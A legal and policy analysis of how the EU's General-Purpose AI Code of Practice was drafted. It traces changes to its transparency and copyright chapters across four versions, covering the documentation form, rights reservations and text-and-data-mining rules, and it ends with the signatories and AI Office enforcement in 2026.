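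The procedural argument starts from harmonised standards, which the EU's Court of Justice treats as "part of EU law". The bodies that write them must therefore respect the rule of law, and a separate regulation governs how they work. Ebers expected the court to treat the Code the same way once the Commission had approved it through an implementing act, a binding measure for carrying out existing legislation. Yet the Code's drafters had no comparable procedural rules, only Article 56, which Ebers called vague. In Ebers' view, the process lacked structured rules, transparency and democratic safeguards as a result.

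Ebers is right that Article 56 contains little about procedure. It sets out who may take part but has no rules on who drafts the code, how long participants have to comment, or whether anyone must publish minutes. It requires the AI Office and the AI Board to aim for a code that takes account of the interests of all interested parties, but that is a goal for the content and gives participants no right to a further round of comments. The article does not forbid separate workshops for providers or a closed final stage, so the claim that the procedure was unlawful has to rest on general principles and on the comparison with standards.

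That comparison is weaker than Ebers suggests. Article 53 reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, whereas Ebers wrote that an approved Code would also give it to signatories. Signatories could use the Code from August 2025 because the Commission and the AI Board had assessed it favourably, without the implementing act that Ebers thought necessary for it to take effect. In early 2026 the European Ombudsman was still asking the Commission how it would decide whether to adopt such an act. If the Commission adopts one, Ebers' argument will become more pressing, because the Code would then have general validity across the EU.

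Ebers also overstated the lack of political involvement, describing a process "without input from the European Parliament, and without oversight from Member States". The Commission's timetable includes a briefing for the AI Board on 10 December 2024, an invitation from Parliament to the AI Office and the Chairs the next day, and a meeting between the Chairs and a Board subgroup in January. These meetings gave politicians and governments a chance to comment but did not give Parliament a vote.

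The complaint about transparency is stronger. The AI Office kept the survey answers confidential, participants reportedly never got the workshop minutes, and the Chairs wrote the final text out of public view. Standards bodies work under rules that outsiders can appeal to in such cases, but participants in the Code had only the AI Office's promises, which Article 56 gave them no way to enforce.

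## How the transparency and copyright text changed

Working Group 1's rules covered much the same subjects in all four versions, but the Chairs reorganised the text several times and rewrote most of the duties.

| Version | Transparency | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Measures 1 and 2 | Measures 3 to 5, with 12 sub-measures |
| Second draft | one commitment, 2 measures | one commitment, 11 measures |
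| Third draft | one commitment, 3 measures | one commitment, 6 measures |
| Final text | separate chapter, 3 measures | separate chapter, 5 measures |

The second draft was the most detailed. Each of its copyright measures had at least one key performance indicator, such as a list of the piracy websites that a signatory had excluded from crawling. The Chairs dropped the indicators in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its opening statement, by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, lists simplification as one of the main aims. Peukert and Castets-Renard added in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, Copyright Section* (2025) that parts of some indicators were kept in the measures. For example, a signatory still had to describe its copyright policy in a single document, but no longer had to keep the list of piracy websites.

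### From a table to a form

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had a table of 15 items for providers to document, from the model's name to its energy consumption. One column showed what the authorities could see and another showed what downstream providers could see. The second draft, which the European Commission published five weeks later, kept the 15 items but split most of them into specific facts. For energy, providers were to record who owned the training hardware, where it was, the mix of energy sources, the consumption in megawatt-hours and the estimated emissions.

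The third draft replaced the table with the Model Documentation Form. Oliver and Bommasani explained in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Section* that signatories could use it to document everything "in a single place". The form consists mostly of tick-boxes, numbers and short descriptions. The recommended length is 20 words for the model's architecture and 200 or 300 for many of the longer answers.

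It also covers less than the second draft's table. The Chairs kept the energy used in training but removed the hardware's owner and location, the energy mix and the emissions. They also removed the share of training data from each source, the names of organisations managing human data workers, and methods for dealing with copyrighted material in the data. These cuts may reflect providers' survey answers about which items were burdensome, but nobody outside the process can check this.

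The first two drafts required all providers covered by the transparency rules to document their tests and the results. In the third draft's form, only providers of models with systemic risk had to describe their evaluations. The final form has no entry for evaluations, because the extra documentation for those models moved to the Safety and Security chapter. But Article 53 requires ordinary providers to document testing and evaluation results too, so it seems a provider could complete the whole form without documenting everything the article requires.

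### Who sees the form

Each entry in the form shows which of three recipients it is for: the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Signatories must give downstream providers their part without waiting for a request. The AI Office and national authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office asks, either on its own initiative or for a national authority. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and may ask only for items "strictly necessary" for its own or the national authority's work at that time.

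Article 53 already required providers to give documentation to the authorities on request. The Chairs added detailed conditions for these requests in the third draft and kept them in the final text. All four versions only encourage signatories to consider publishing the information, so rightsholders, researchers and the general public have no right to see the form.

In the final version, Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter*, also varied how precise the figures are for each recipient:

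| Fact | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | two significant figures | a range | a range |
| Amount of training data | two significant figures | one significant figure | – |
| Computation used for training | two significant figures | order of magnitude | – |
| Training time | days, and days per type of chip | a range, such as 1–3 months | – |
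| Energy used for training | two significant figures | two significant figures | – |

Parameters are the numerical values that a model learns in training, and their number is a rough measure of its size. Under the second draft, downstream providers would have received the exact number.

The final text made four other notable changes:

- Signatories may use another format instead of the form, as long as they document everything in it.
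- They must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. In the third draft, the ten years began only when the model left the market.
- They must answer a downstream provider's request for additional information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. The third draft required only "a timely manner".
- They may enter "N/A" for training energy if they cannot estimate it because a hardware or computing supplier has not given them critical information. They must still state what kind of information is missing.

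The "N/A" option is probably the exemption that led to the complaint and the inquiry by the European Ombudsman.

*How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, published on CCIA's policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, criticised the third draft's vague references to "additional information" for downstream providers and called for clear protection for trade secrets. The final text limits the additional information to what downstream providers need to integrate the model and comply with the Act, and explicitly protects trade secrets. Both changes match CCIA's requests, but the trade-secret wording comes almost directly from Article 53, so the Chairs could easily have added it without lobbying. The 14-day limit mainly helps downstream companies.

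### The exception for text and data mining

Text and data mining is the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns and other information. It usually involves copying the material, which would normally require the rightsholder's permission. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for mining without permission, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. For works available online, the rightsholder can do this in machine-readable form.

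The Act's copyright duty refers to this exception, but the EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether it covers training AI models. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026), the first generative-AI copyright case to reach the court is a Hungarian dispute between Like Company and Google over the Gemini chatbot. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, but analysed them anyway. He found that applying the exception to training would not conflict with the normal exploitation of works or unreasonably prejudice rightsholders. His opinion supports the view that the exception covers training, but it is only advisory.

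### The copyright duties, draft by draft

| Duty | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check third-party datasets | "reasonable copyright due diligence" | "reasonable and proportionate efforts" | "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | no measure |
| Follow robots.txt | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Follow other rights reservations | "best efforts" | "best efforts" | "best efforts" | "identify and comply with" |
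| Limit infringing outputs | "reasonable downstream copyright measures" | "best efforts to prevent an overfitting" | "reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk" | "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" |
| Publish a summary of the copyright policy | no | yes | "encouraged" | "encouraged" |
| Publish information on crawlers and reservations | yes | yes | "reasonable measures" to let rightsholders obtain it | yes |
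| Avoid piracy websites | "reasonable measures" | "reasonable and proportionate measures" | "reasonable efforts" | yes, if officially recognised as infringing |

Several of these duties were weakest in the third draft, although the second draft already used the phrase "reasonable efforts". Peukert and Castets-Renard dropped the phrase from the final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Copyright Chapter*. They replaced it with firmer duties on piracy websites and outputs, but removed the duty on third-party datasets.

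Unlike the third draft's copyright section and the final transparency chapter, the final copyright chapter has no introductory note, so the Chairs did not explain these last changes in the chapter.

### Datasets from third parties

Under the second draft, signatories training on data collected by others would have asked suppliers of private datasets for assurances about copyright and checked whether they were plausible. Where the assurances were insufficient, especially for public datasets, signatories would have examined random samples. After the first draft, COMMUNIA had asked for an exemption for openly licensed datasets, unless the provider had negotiated its own contract for them, but the second draft explicitly applied the checks to public datasets.

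The third draft reduced all this to a duty to ask whether whoever crawled the data had followed robots.txt. A signatory could look for the answer on the supplier's website. COMMUNIA's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025) criticised the focus on web-crawled data as a blind spot. The final text drops even that duty and only points out that copyright law still applies to content that third parties have scraped.

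The law firm William Fry considers this a significant loss, warning in *EU publishes final draft of general purpose AI code of practice* that there is now "no detailed legal check" on whether a dataset's collection complied with copyright law. This is mostly right, but the Model Documentation Form provides a partial substitute by requiring providers to describe how they obtained the rights to data from third parties, unless the public training summary already covers it. The AI Office can ask for this description, but rightsholders cannot.

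Dropping the measure saved providers work, but it is unclear whether lobbying played a part. The objections to the third draft in CCIA's blog post do not include the measure. Google's and Microsoft's papers to member states were confidential, so their influence on a particular measure is hard to trace.

### Rights reservations

Every version of the Code required signatories to follow robots.txt. The argument was mostly about other ways of reserving rights, such as metadata attached to an image or a song. COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) called for signatories to commit equally to every standardised, machine-readable method. According to COMMUNIA, the Chairs replied that the Code could only require compliance with reservations based on an international standard.

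COMMUNIA found this unconvincing because the copyright directive requires only machine readability, and COMMUNIA's legal argument is the stronger one. The law firm Slaughter and May makes a related point in *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*. The directive's requirement to respect a reservation is absolute, so a company that trained its model in the EU could make the "best efforts" the Code required and still fall outside the exception.

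CCIA, by contrast, objected to new protocols that rightsholders could "unilaterally impose" without AI developers. That description does not fit the third draft well, since a protocol had to come from either a cross-industry standard-setting process or EU-level discussions that included AI providers.

The final text made concessions to both sides. Signatories must now comply with other appropriate protocols, whereas before they only had to make their best efforts to do so. But the duty covers a protocol only if a European or international standards body has adopted it, or if it is technically implementable, widely used by rightsholders and "generally agreed" in the EU-level discussions. Future versions of robots.txt are covered only once the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the standard, has shown that they are workable. AI providers take part in the discussions, so it would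 be hard to call a protocol generally agreed if they all rejected it.

SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) reported that the Commission began consulting in December 2025 on protocols for reserving rights against text and data mining. Boek9's *Consultatie EC over protocollen rechtenvoorbehoud op tekst-datamining onder AI-wet en GPAI-gedragscode* reproduces the Commission's plan to hold workshops, publish a list of agreed solutions and review the list at least every two years. How much the stronger wording helps photographers or songwriters depends largely on that list.

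A smaller change affected companies that run search engines. The first draft required them to ensure that websites could block their AI crawlers without becoming harder to find in search results. From the second draft on, the Chairs only encouraged this. Google and Microsoft benefited because both run search engines, but that does not show that either asked for the change.

### Infringing outputs

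A model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them in its outputs. At the November 2024 meeting, providers objected to a measure on downstream outputs, but the Chairs kept one in all four versions.

COMMUNIA had more success with a narrower objection. The second draft had targeted infringing output that was "identical or recognisably similar" to works used in training. COMMUNIA argued that an output can resemble a protected work without infringing copyright, for example if it is a parody or a quotation. The Chairs removed the quoted words in the third draft, which COMMUNIA welcomed. The Chairs also reduced the duty to reasonable efforts against memorisation that "repeatedly" led to infringing outputs.

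The final text dropped "repeatedly" and required technical safeguards, but only against outputs that reproduce training content "in an infringing manner". This gave rightsholders stronger protection and still met COMMUNIA's concern about outputs that lawfully resemble training content.

The second draft required every signatory to prohibit infringing uses in its terms. COMMUNIA pointed out that a licence with such a restriction would no longer qualify as open source, and the third draft exempted open-source models. Under the final text, providers of these models must instead alert users in the documentation that infringing uses are prohibited.

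### What rightsholders can find out

The second draft introduced a duty to publish a summary of the copyright policy. The third draft changed this to an encouragement, and it remained one. COMMUNIA saw the change as a sign that AI companies opposed such openness, and argued that the Code could only go as far as providers were willing to sign. That explanation is plausible, but there is also a legal one. The Act requires providers to have a copyright policy but not to publish it, and CCIA had argued that the Code should not go beyond the Act.

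Neither explanation fits the changes to the duty to provide information about crawlers. The third draft weakened this duty too, but the final text restored it and also requires signatories to offer automatic notifications of updates, such as a web feed. The AI Office went over the duty again at a meeting of signatories on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

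The third draft also narrowed the complaints that rightsholders could make to signatories. The second draft had let them complain about the unauthorised use of their works in training, but from the third draft on, they could complain only that a signatory had broken its commitments under the Code. The final text added a duty for signatories to handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time.

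In its paper *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, the Swedish rights alliance Rättighetsalliansen criticised the narrower provision on complaints, but it was more worried about piracy. The duty to avoid pirate websites in the code's third draft covered only those that courts or public authorities had recognised as such, and the alliance pointed out that court cases are slow and pirate sites numerous. The final text made this duty firmer but did not extend it to other sites, so the objection still applies.

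### Reception and the position in late 2026

The Commission gave the Code as a whole a favourable opinion on 1 August 2025, but the cultural sector was less satisfied. *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*, from the Network of European Museum Organisations (NEMO), notes that the sector continued to call for authorisation, payment and transparency. The Code does not require payment to rightsholders, and it does not affect commercial licensing agreements.

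Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha among the first signatories. Google and Microsoft signed despite the industry's complaints, while Meta had already announced that it would not. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic but still not Meta. It is unclear why there were fewer than the original 26.

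Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported the company's plan on 31 July, and the Commission's list confirms that it signed no other chapter. Because xAI rejected both of Working Group 1's chapters, it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

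There is no sign that anyone has revised either chapter. In September 2026, the Commission's page still offered the July 2025 Code and mentioned no new version. In a reply to Parliament, the European Commission (2026) also described the signatories' duties on rights reservations in the terms of the original text.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over providers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the earlier supervision as "very cooperative". The AI Office now expects providers to have their documentation ready, and to have either signed the Code or found another way to comply.
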